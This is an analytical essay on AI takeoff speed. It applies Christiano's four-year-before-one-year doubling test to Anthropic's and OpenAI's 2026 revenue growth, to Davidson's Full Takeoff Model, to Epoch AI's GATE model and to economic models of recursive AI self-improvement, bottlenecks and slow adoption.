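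Anthropic's revenue has been growing far faster than the threshold, and OpenAI's just under it. Their combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was between five and six times what it was a year earlier. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that this total mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. This makes the companies' sizes hard to compare but affects their growth rates less.

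Full-year growth doesn't show that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed recently, from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. That was still above the threshold of tripling in a year, which requires 32% a quarter, and four quarters at 47% would multiply its revenue by 4.6. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, then rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion during October, according to company figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Twelve months at that pace would multiply it by almost five.

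The evidence for OpenAI is less clear. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources in September who said OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Later reports put it at about $50 billion, which fits a $10 billion quarter better. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it was still about $50 billion two months later. Two months is a short period, but it shows how far a growth rate can move from its yearly average.

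Neither company is likely to keep growing as fast as it has. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gives a revenue target for Anthropic of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. To reach that from October's run rate, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow only about 1.7-fold a year. An AI sector that kept growing at that rate would never double world output in a year.

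Growth at other software firms also suggests that Anthropic's growth will slow. *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* quotes an analysis of fast-growing software companies with revenue above $50 million, in which growth rates tended to fall by a third to a half with each doubling of revenue. Anthropic would need almost four more doublings to reach 1% of today's world output. If its growth started at 4.6-fold a year and followed this pattern, it would have slowed to between 25% and 75% a year by then. This estimate is rough, because the pattern comes from much smaller firms and OpenAI's growth is unprecedented, according to the same analysis. New AI companies could also keep the whole sector growing after the first ones slowed.

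### From revenue to world output

World output counts value added, which is roughly a company's sales minus its purchases from other firms. Revenue includes the cost of those purchases, so adding up companies' revenues would count the same computing power twice, once when a cloud provider sold it to Anthropic and again when Anthropic sold answers that used it.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists fees to cloud providers, rent for data centres, equipment leases and energy bills among Anthropic's costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. Subtracting this spending from revenue leaves about $7.3 billion, before subtracting anything else it bought. A year earlier, the difference was negative, with spending of $2.33 billion and revenue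 of $1.16 billion, so a growth factor for it would be meaningless, even though revenue grew 14-fold. The subtraction is also crude, since some of the spending goes on training future models and is closer to investment than to a running cost.

What Anthropic pays suppliers such as Amazon for computing still counts toward world output, as value added by them or by their own suppliers. But what Anthropic's customers do with its products matters more for world output. Most of its revenue comes from businesses, which use AI to make other things. If a firm pays $1 million for AI and produces $3 million more, output rises by more than AI revenue. If the AI only replaces $1 million of other software, output may not rise at all. If it replaces workers, the gain depends partly on whether they find other work.

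When prices fall, revenue growth also understates growth in the amount of AI work. World output is adjusted for inflation, so if the price of a given piece of AI work halves while revenue triples, the amount of work has grown sixfold. OpenAI has been cutting its prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times. Revenue growth could therefore be below the threshold while the amount of AI work grows well above it.

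Whatever the right adjustment, these revenues are still small compared with the world economy. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to World Bank figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's of about $50 billion add up to 0.11% of world output. On the path where AI output triples every year, AI's share of the economy is about twelve times that when the crucial four years begin. Even if all the extra revenue of the past year had been new output, it would have added less than a tenth of a percentage point to world growth. The figures show that an AI business can grow faster than threefold a year while it is tiny, but the test depends on its growth when it is much larger.

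Christiano thinks the most important question is how much general AI systems earn before they transform the economy. At the time, he guessed that they earned billions of dollars a year and that this revenue was growing two- to fourfold annually. If it reaches tens of trillions before the transformation, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely. He finds it easy to imagine AI adding trillions well before superintelligence, because one can list enough uses for it or extrapolate its growth for another five to ten years. He suspects that people who can't imagine this expect transformative AI in the 2020s, while he thinks the 2030s more likely. The date matters because slower growth would take longer to bring AI revenue to that scale. From a combined $131 billion, AI revenue would match today's world output in about three years if it grew tenfold a year, but in more than seven if it grew 2.5-fold.

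Tens of trillions of dollars of AI output, simply added to human output, would not be enough to double the total in four years. If human output grew at 2% a year from $118 trillion, AI would have to add about $108 trillion over that time. With $30 trillion from AI, the total would rise by only about a third. Christiano's conclusion therefore holds only if AI raises output by much more than its own revenue, as it would if AI and people were complements, or if AI keeps growing for a while longer before the first one-year doubling begins.

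If AI revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions of dollars before AI transforms the economy, Christiano thinks whether takeoff counts as fast depends heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI. When he wrote, he put the total value of AI in the low hundreds of billions. Observer reports that by November 2026, investors were valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic's share offer valued it at up to about $1.02 trillion. Christiano imagines alien accountants who count AI research on Earth at the present value of everything it will lead to. He thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely by their accounts, because output would rise while the research was still going on. But official measures of world output don't include gains in the value of companies, so they would count the same research at little more than its cost.

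## Davidson's model of gradual automation

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model covers the period in which AI does parts of people's jobs, which is left out when a model simply adds an AI sector to a human one. He divides cognitive work into tasks, has AI take them over gradually, and calculates output along the way. He published the model in 2023 in his *Takeoff speeds report* and in a long summary for Open Philanthropy. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" forecast with existing economic research on automation, including a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Cotra's forecast uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI.

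### How the model works

The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Davidson multiplies the quality of AI algorithms, the computing power that a dollar buys and the dollars spent. The result is the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Effective compute determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. In his best guess, AI can do 20% of tasks after a run equivalent to 10³² arithmetic operations with 2020's algorithms, and all of them after 10³⁶.
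3. AI takes over those tasks if there are enough chips to replace everyone doing them. There nearly always are, because training such systems takes far more computing power than running them.
4. Automation raises world output, which pays for more chips and larger training runs. It also speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Effective compute rises, and AI can do more tasks.

Investment by people also drives the model. Davidson assumes that governments and companies "wake up" to AI's value once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, and then increase investment about as fast as they can. The largest training run's share of the world's chips triples each year until it reaches a limit. The number of chips doubles roughly every three years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. Including hardware improvements, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold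 a year later.

At those rates, and without any help from AI, going from 20% to 100% of tasks would take about eight years. Further delays in the full simulation raise this to 12 years. Letting AI contribute to output and research reduces it to five.

Davidson uses a small example to show why AI's help matters so much. Let d be the distance left to full automation, starting at 1. Without AI's help, progress moves at a constant speed of 1, so the last 80% of the distance takes 0.8 units of time. If AI's help raises the speed to 1/d, the same stretch takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units. This is 2.5 times as fast, about the same speed-up as in his simulations.

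### The gap between 20% and 100%

The factor of 10,000 between 10³² and 10³⁶ is among the model's most important and least certain inputs. Davidson thinks any factor from 10 to 10⁸ is plausible, and his evidence comes from very different sources.

Evidence from human brains suggests that the gap is small. Davidson estimates from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 110. He thinks this gain would be enough to go from doing under 20% of tasks to doing nearly all of them. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times as much computing power to train, or only ten times as much if training scaled as human learning does.

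Differences between tasks suggest a larger gap. Extrapolating from language models' test scores suggests that some tests take about 10,000 times more computing power to master than others, and real jobs vary more than tests do. If the easiest tasks require training on problems that take ten seconds and the hardest require training on problems that take a month, the gap could exceed a factor of 100,000.

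Partial automation may also be difficult in practice. An AI that can write a presentation from a suitable plan is of little use if preparing the plan takes as long as writing the presentation. Firms might then automate very little until AI could do whole jobs, which would narrow the gap.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objects to how Davidson combines this evidence, because several of the estimates are lower bounds and averaging lower bounds makes no sense. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 100 and another that it is at least 10,000, then it is at least 10,000. Brain size is a particularly loose bound, because some tasks are much easier for AI than for people and others are much harder. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do. The reviewer therefore thinks that if the model is right, takeoff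 could be slower than Davidson predicts.

### How long takeoff lasts

To allow for this uncertainty, Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. He rejected combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many of the large gaps and lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

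The median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years. One run in ten took under 0.8 years, and one in ten took over 12.5. These figures leave out runs in which AI did not reach full automation by 2100.

The short runs usually combine a small gap with plenty of room to enlarge the biggest training run. In one of Davidson's examples, a single company buys most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and trains a system with 100 times as much computing power as any before it. If the gap is 100 or less, that purchase alone could take AI across it.

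These are times between levels of capability. To apply Christiano's test, they have to be turned into output.

### From automated tasks to world output

Suppose that AI automates a share x of all tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work as before. If AI does as much work on each automated task as people now do on each remaining one, total output also rises to 1/(1 − x) times its old level.

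AI could do much more than that on its tasks, but the human tasks would then hold output back. A standard formula for combining tasks that complement each other is

Y = [xA^ρ + (1 − x)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is AI's work on each automated task, and H is people's work on each remaining task, all measured relative to their levels before automation. H is therefore 1/(1 − x). ρ determines how much a scarce task limits total output, and Davidson's best guess for it is −0.5. As A grows without limit, A^ρ falls toward zero and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^(−2) × 1/(1 − x), or 1/(1 − x)³.

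| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI only matches people on each task | Output with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

Output gets close to the upper figures only with a great deal of AI. If half of all tasks are automated, output is 4.6 times its old level when AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, and 6.6 times when AI does 100 times as much. But AI labour could be very abundant. Davidson's best guess is that by the time anyone trains an AI that can do every cognitive task, there will be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of it.

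### How the pace of automation sets the doublings

If AI only matches people, output doubles whenever AI automates half of the tasks that people still do. With unlimited AI, automating 21% of them is enough to double output. So if AI takes over tasks at a steady pace, each doubling takes half as long as the last in the first case and 79% as long in the second. Successive doubling times therefore differ by factors of 2 and 1.26, both well below 4.

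The sharpest break therefore comes at the beginning, when output moves from doubling every 23 years to its first doubling driven by AI. How sharp it is depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks. The table below assumes automation starts from zero and continues at a steady pace. The doubling times leave out ordinary growth, but the last column includes it at 3% a year.

| Years from 20% to 100% | First three doublings if AI matches people (years) | First three doublings with unlimited AI (years) | Christiano's test |
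|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.2, 0.16, 0.13 | Fails in both cases |
| 2.9 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | Just fails if AI matches people; clearly fails with unlimited AI |
| 12.5 | 7.8, 3.9, 2.0 | 3.2, 2.6, 2.0 | Passes in both cases |

The dividing line is almost exactly Davidson's median of 2.9 years if AI matches people, and about 4.9 years if AI is unlimited. A larger effect on output makes the test harder to pass here because growth jumps as soon as automation begins.

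Automation probably wouldn't begin that abruptly. Suppose that AI takes four years to automate the first 20% of tasks and another 2.9 years to automate the rest. With unlimited AI, output almost exactly doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. If AI only matches people, output rises by a factor of 1.9 over those four years. So at Davidson's median speed, small changes to the path of automation can determine whether a four-year doubling comes first. Progress before AI can do 20% of tasks matters too, although his main measure of takeoff speed starts at that point.

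The feedback from AI to better algorithms doesn't create a sharp break by itself. Davidson defines r as the number of times algorithms' efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. The ratio of each efficiency doubling time to the next is then 2^(1 − 1/r). This is 1.15 at his central estimate of r = 1.25 and 1.5 at r = 2.5, and it stays below 2 however large r is. As he says, an explosion in software quality does not guarantee a fast takeoff, though it does make the switch from human to AI research quicker.

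### The growth in the simulations

Davidson's summary gives the median doubling time of world output at four dates, counting back from when AI could automate every cognitive task.

| Years before full automation | Median doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years |

In Davidson's model, growth accelerates well before full automation, going from 5% to 20% a year in a little under five years. Doubling times therefore pass through the intermediate range. But if growth rises smoothly, output increases by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, which is slightly less than a doubling.

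This calculation joins medians from different runs, so the resulting path may not match any single run. The *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website gives a 74% probability of slow takeoff. If "slow takeoff" there means passing Christiano's test, about three-quarters of the runs pass. If it has the definition in Davidson's report, which requires every ratio to be 2 or less, the share that passes Christiano's test should be even higher. Many runs could pass comfortably even though the path through the medians narrowly fails.

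### Davidson's own guess

Davidson's own best guess, which doesn't rest on the simulation alone, is that a couple of the coming ratios will be 3 or 4 and later ones will be slightly below 2. He puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%, but also finds it plausible that every ratio will be below 2. None of the ratios he calculated for the past 7,000 years is above 3.

Davidson's probability of a ratio above 8 differs from the probability of failing Christiano's test, because the test depends on where in the sequence the large ratio falls. If successive doublings take 24, 8 and 1 years, the last two have a ratio of 8 and the sequence fails, because output grows by only 41% in the four years before the one-year doubling. If they take 24, 3 and 1.5 years, the first two have a ratio of 8, but the sequence passes because the three-year doubling comes before any one-year doubling.

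Davidson also imagines AI's share of tasks rising quickly from under 10% to over 80%. Output could then go from doubling every 20 years to doubling every two, which he counts as a fast takeoff. Even with this tenfold change, growth would pass Christiano's main test if output completed a two-year doubling before growth sped up again.

### Jumps in capability

In the model, AI's abilities improve continuously as effective compute rises. The closest it comes to a jump is a very small gap, which a few months of extra investment could cross. The model can't represent an idea that suddenly takes AI across a large gap without much more effective compute.

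Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a jump in AI capability around the human range equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Mostly for this reason, he adds about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts under a year. He also lengthens his takeoff estimates by about 30%, because gathering data, deploying AI in research and moving workers to new tasks take time. His final estimates have a median of three years, with a 10% chance of under 0.3 years and a 10% chance of over 20 years.

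The reviewer thinks sudden advances, such as chain-of-thought prompting, are a bigger problem for the model. That technique made existing language models much better at reasoning, and the reviewer doubts that a measure of training efficiency can capture this improvement. A few more tricks of that kind might bring AI to human level within years.

The reviewer also questions whether a better algorithm is worth the same multiple of computing power at every scale. One comparison found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gained more from scale than an older design called the LSTM. The reviewer calculates that going from training runs of 10²⁴ operations to runs of 10³⁶ would make the transformer's advantage about 150 times larger. Three such advances before human-level AI would make Davidson's estimate of algorithmic progress wrong by a factor of several million. A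 single comparison is weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, but if the reviewer is right, takeoff would be faster than the model predicts.

### Delays in using AI

Davidson's model leaves out the time between developing an AI and putting it to work, so he warns that its simulated growth of world output is probably too high. He partly allows for this delay by counting a task as automated only if firms could make the necessary changes within a year.

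A delay of the same length at every level of AI would mostly postpone the growth. Delays that shrink as AI improves matter more for Christiano's test. For example, firms might need three years to adopt AI that can do 20% of tasks, but only one year to adopt AI that can do all of them. If AI took 2.9 years to get from the first level to the second, firms would go from using the first to using the second in 0.9 years. A path that was near the test's threshold would then clearly fail it.

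Davidson treats adoption difficulties partly as a reason for a smaller gap. The reviewer accepts that adoption difficulties and a smaller gap can both shorten takeoff, but argues that the resulting growth may be completely different. Since delays also limit runaway self-improvement, the reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that the delays would shrink towards zero or to include them in the model.

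Davidson expects only short delays in adopting AI for AI research and chip production, because these industries face less regulation and don't depend on customers trusting AI. AI capabilities could therefore keep accelerating while the rest of the economy was slow to adopt AI. He thinks AI that could kill everyone might arrive before AI is adding $10 trillion a year to world output. The intermediate doublings in his simulations might then not happen in the real economy, even if he is right about AI's capabilities.

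### The limit from physical capital

The formula also assumes that output depends only on cognitive work. In the full model, capital (machines, buildings and equipment) does a fixed share of tasks, and neither people nor AI can replace it. Davidson says in his summary that output could rise about sixfold with unlimited AI but no extra capital. In a footnote to his main report, he says about fourfold.

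The difference may come from the share of tasks that capital does. With a share of one half, which Davidson uses elsewhere in the main report, and ρ at −0.5, the limit is 1/0.5², or 4. A share of 0.41 gives a limit of 6. Both limits allow at least two doublings, so neither rules out a four-year or a one-year doubling.

Even so, a limit on capital can change the result of the test. If the limit is 4, automating half of all tasks raises output at most 2.2-fold instead of eightfold, and automating 75% raises it at most 3.2-fold instead of 64-fold. If automation is again steady, takes 2.9 years to go from 20% to 100%, and makes AI labour unlimited, output under this limit doubles in 1.6 years and again in the next two years, with growth peaking at about 55% a year. Output does not double within one year until the economy has more capital. By then it has already doubled within four years, so a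 path that clearly failed the test without the limit would pass.

This has the opposite effect to shrinking delays, and it also depends on capital taking time to build. In Davidson's model, faster growth also speeds up investment, and later models examine more closely how fast capital could grow. Davidson leaves out AI's contribution to research outside hardware and software. Such research could raise the limit by finding better ways to use existing machines. He expects this effect to be smaller at first, because doubling the work put into production raises output at once, while doubling research only speeds up technological progress.

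### Inputs that have gone out of date

Davidson based the model on an AI industry much smaller than today's. He took the largest training run to be that of a Google language model, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and cost roughly $10 million. He put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments for a single year are now more than three times that amount.

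This investment has come much earlier than Davidson's "wake-up" rule suggests. He estimates that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, which makes 6% worth about $3 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is far below that, although revenue is a poor measure of what AI could do if firms adopted it everywhere.

Early investment brings powerful AI closer, but it can also make the later takeoff slower. Some of the speed in Davidson's simulations comes from devoting a rapidly growing share of the world's chips to a single training run. In 2022 he thought this share could still grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, but he expected that by 2030 only 10-fold to 100-fold growth would remain possible. Any of this growth that happens before AI can do 20% of tasks can't speed up the move from 20% to 100%.

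Davidson's assumption about algorithmic progress was cautious even in 2023. He assumed that the efficiency of algorithms doubled every 2.5 years before the wake-up, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. Elsewhere in the same summary, he says it doubles roughly every year. Doubling r to 2.5, in line with measured progress in image recognition, would bring human-level AI forward by about three years and make takeoff faster.

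The default simulations also ignore that giving a trained AI more time to think can compensate for a smaller training run. OpenAI found that having a model produce 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and pick the best one helped as much as making it 30 times larger. Including this trade-off brings full automation forward by about five years in Davidson's best guess. The reviewer thought the case for it was strong enough that it should be on by default.

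Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where users can enter their own values for these inputs and see how the results change. The *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* gives five arguments for moving the model's dates later. A reader's review published with *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* calls the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

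Takeoff speed depends most on how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every task. Davidson's main simulations use a median requirement of about 10³⁶ operations and give a median date of 2043 for full automation. Lowering the median requirement to about 10³¹ moves that date to late 2033 and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. A lower requirement means a smaller compute gap to cross and leaves more room to expand the largest training run during takeoff. In the steady examples, a takeoff of 1.7 years fails Christiano's test whether or not capital limits output. These results give people who expect full automation within the next decade reason to put more weight on a fast takeoff than Davidson's main results suggest.

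## Growth models with bottlenecks, investment and delays

Economists who study AI often ask whether it will make growth explosive, usually defined as more than 30% a year. At 30%, world output doubles every 2.6 years, so an economy could grow explosively for decades without the one-year doubling that Christiano's test requires. The sequence of doublings depends on several things that Davidson's model of gradual automation simplifies, including how far ahead investors look and how long firms take to adopt AI.

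### Weak links

Some kinds of production are limited by their weakest link. Free wiring doesn't help build many more houses if there are too few roofers. The economist Charles Jones expects weak links like this to prevent much of the acceleration AI might otherwise bring. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but slowly improving human labour still holds growth back.

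Davidson's formula for combining tasks shows how much a bottleneck matters. Suppose AI makes a share x of all tasks free, and the people who did them can't move to other work. Output rises to (1 − x)^(1/ρ) times its old level, where ρ is negative and a lower ρ means a scarce task limits output more. Making half of all tasks free quadruples output if ρ is −0.5, but raises it by only 15% if ρ is −5.

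The last two columns below leave out ordinary growth and assume that AI takes over tasks at a steady pace until it can do all of them.

| ρ | Output with half of tasks free | Output with 90% of tasks free | Ratio of successive doubling times | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 100 | 1.4 | Passes |
| −1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | Passes |
| −2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4 | Just passes |
| −5 | 1.15 | 1.6 | 32 | Fails |

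When ρ is −1, output doubles each time AI halves the share of tasks left to people. If AI takes over 5% of all tasks each year, the first four doublings take 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years. AI removes the bottlenecks one after another, which spreads the acceleration over the intermediate doublings that Christiano expects.

With ρ at −5, AI has to do 97% of tasks before output doubles for the first time. At the same steady pace of AI progress, reaching that point takes 19 years, but the next doubling takes seven months, because output can't grow quickly until AI reaches the last few tasks.

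The break is even sharper if a bottleneck disappears all at once. Suppose ρ is −5 and AI takes over 5% of tasks a year until it does 90% of them, with licensing rules protecting the remaining jobs. While the rules hold, output rises by at most about 40% in any four years, even including ordinary growth of 3% a year. If governments then drop the rules, and AI is already good enough to do the protected jobs, output jumps to whatever AI and the available machines can produce.

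These failures require both very strong complements and workers who can't change jobs. If people can move freely to the remaining tasks, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − x), and the ratio of successive doubling times never exceeds 2, however low ρ is. The only sharp break would then come when automation begins, as in Davidson's model.

Epoch AI uses a default of −0.65 for ρ, based on estimates for whole economies that range from about −1.2 to −0.15. All of these values pass the test of being above −2. But the estimates describe long-run substitution, and people may find it much harder to work around a missing task within a year or two. Epoch AI allows for values as low as −5.

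### Investment that anticipates automation

Epoch AI's model in *GATE* (2025) calculates how much it would be worth investing, rather than using a "wake-up" rule like Davidson's. An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research into better chips and algorithms. The planner chooses the mix that maximizes the total value people get from consumption over time, counting later consumption for less.

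By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner is very valuable. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The planner spends most of this money long before AI produces much.

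Adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive, keep the planner from buying everything at once. If u is the computing capacity added in a year, as a share of the existing stock, GATE's default settings multiply the cost of each addition by

((1 + 2u)^4 − 1) / (8u)

Expanding capacity by 50% in a year makes the new capacity 3.75 times as expensive, and expanding it by 100% makes it ten times as expensive. Starting early and building steadily is therefore much cheaper. Epoch AI chose these steep costs because new chip factories typically take about two years to start production.

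Adding I to a stock K of ordinary capital costs I + I²/(2K) by default. If investors spend an amount equal to the whole stock in a year, 73% of it becomes new capital and 27% is lost. Epoch AI's documentation says that about 70% is lost, which seems to reverse the two shares.

The model starts with $450 trillion of capital and $110 trillion of output. Even if people invested all their output in ordinary capital, the capital stock would initially grow by only about 15% a year. An early one-year doubling of output would therefore have to come almost entirely from AI labour. With capital fixed, the combined work of people and AI would have to rise 2.9-fold.

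In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. Growth reaches 23% in 2027, two years after the simulation starts, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

Epoch AI's launch summary, *GATE* (2025), says that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of 3%, and that the gains arrive over roughly a decade. At the top of that range, 60% a year, output doubles every 18 months. GATE therefore produces four-year doublings but, on these figures, no one-year doubling, so Christiano's test has no result. The default run would fail the test only if growth reached 100% by about 2029, because growth of 23% or more doubles output in 3.3 years or less.

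GATE also leaves more time for intermediate doublings than Davidson's model does. Under its default settings, going from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% takes nearly a million times as much effective compute, compared with 10,000 times as much in Davidson's model.

Potlogea and Ho also tried a more pessimistic version, in which workers can't change tasks, research spending is much less effective, and investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. When AI can do 40% of tasks, output grows 12% a year, a rate that doubles it in about six years. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The frictions here add a slower doubling before the fast ones.

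Investors' doubts could also make takeoff more abrupt. Once AI passes 30% of tasks in this version, the planner learns that full automation is possible and makes a new plan. Investment that doubt had held back could then rise sharply. The model's adjustment costs would spread out the rise, but a real economy with spare factories or idle data centres might respond much faster.

Epoch AI warns against treating any of these numbers as forecasts. GATE leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work, which makes its growth too fast. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which makes its growth too slow. Its most useful result is that growth can pass through intermediate rates even when investors expect full automation.

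### When AI research feeds on itself

GATE doesn't include the feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this loop would be strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no further growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power.

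Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and let E be the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when A is 1% higher. E is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second is that better algorithms make AI more capable, and so more useful for research. Progress accelerates if E is greater than 1.

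Christiano's test has a different threshold. While E stays constant, A follows the same equation as the historical curve, with b equal to E − 1. If world output rises in proportion to A, the ratio of successive doubling times is 2^(E − 1), which exceeds 4 only when E is above 3. For any E between 1 and 3, growth explodes, but world output still passes through a four-year doubling.

If output rises as A^m, with m below 1, the ratio becomes 2^((E − 1)/m). An E of 1.5 passes if m is at least 1/4 and fails if m is 1/5.

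Cunningham and colleagues don't model the path of output, but they give a reason it might not track progress in AI research. AI could become very good at narrow tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at most other work. The narrow skills would be enough to keep the research loop going. Output would then stay near its old path until the progress spread to broader skills, and much of that progress might spread at once.

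### How close the research loop is

Cunningham and colleagues compare the condition with current evidence by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the loop sustains itself if those seven points triple research effort. Each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

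When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers' work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but expect the return on each point to be rising.

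This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the current 9%. A faster rise in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

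Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's computing use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress then slows until AI can help with the other process too. A spurt like this could add to world output without leading to further doublings.

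### Feedback through the economy

Better AI can also raise output, which pays for more chips and research. Loops that are each too weak to cause acceleration can cause it together. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplified condition, a software loop of strength 0.6 and economic loops of combined strength 0.5 add up to 1.1, above the threshold of 1 for acceleration.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) generalized this condition in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

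The date at which output becomes infinite doesn't determine whether the path passes Christiano's test. If world output started at 3% growth and followed a single hyperbolic curve to infinity in six years, the exponent b would have to be about 5.6. Output would rise by only a third in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the path would fail. But if automation first raised growth to about 18% a year, output could reach infinity in the same six years with b equal to 1. It would then triple in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the path would pass despite starting with a jump in growth.

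The loops also differ in how visible they would be in world output. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, about 65% for better chip designs alone, and 80% for chip production alone. Chip production, the most likely of the three to work, requires factories, equipment and power stations, which all count towards output as people build them. Software could improve enormously with little of this activity.

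The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about growth in general. They find that automating all production would greatly raise growth, because machines could make more machines. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it on its own.

### When firms are slow to adopt AI

In GATE's default run, AI is put to work as soon as it is capable and there are enough chips to run it, but real firms take time to reorganise. Suppose that a new AI system would quadruple world output if everyone used it, and that output rises by the same amount each year until adoption is complete. If we ignore ordinary growth, the length of the adoption period has a large effect on how long each doubling takes.

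| Years until everyone uses the system | Time for output to double | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | Fails |
| 6 | 2 years | No one-year doubling |
| 12 | 4 years | No one-year doubling |

Slow adoption can therefore turn a fast takeoff into a four-year doubling with no one-year doubling after it. To pass the test, the economy would need further gains from later systems. The one-year doubling could follow if those systems spread much faster than the original one because firms had already reorganised around AI.

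AI adoption has had little measurable effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. Opposition could also slow investment. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local resistance.

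### If output never doubles in a year

An economist could accept that AI will do most work and still expect output never to double within a year. Laws may reserve some jobs for people, and customers may prefer a human teacher or nurse. Buildings and machines also take time to produce. At the costs GATE assumes, doubling the capital stock in a year would take more than four years of today's output. If people invested 30% of their output, each unit of capital would have to produce about 14 times as much as it does now for the stock to double every year. AI labour might double output within a year once without that increase, but further doublings would soon need more capital.

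Some estimates of growth with AI are far too low for output to double in a year. RAND, an American research institute, estimated that AI that can fully replace workers would add an average of 3.8 percentage points more to annual growth than AI that only assists them. RAND describes its results as an upper bound on the possible economic gains. Even if assistive AI had already raised growth to 5%, full replacement would raise it to 8.8%, and output would take just over eight years to double.

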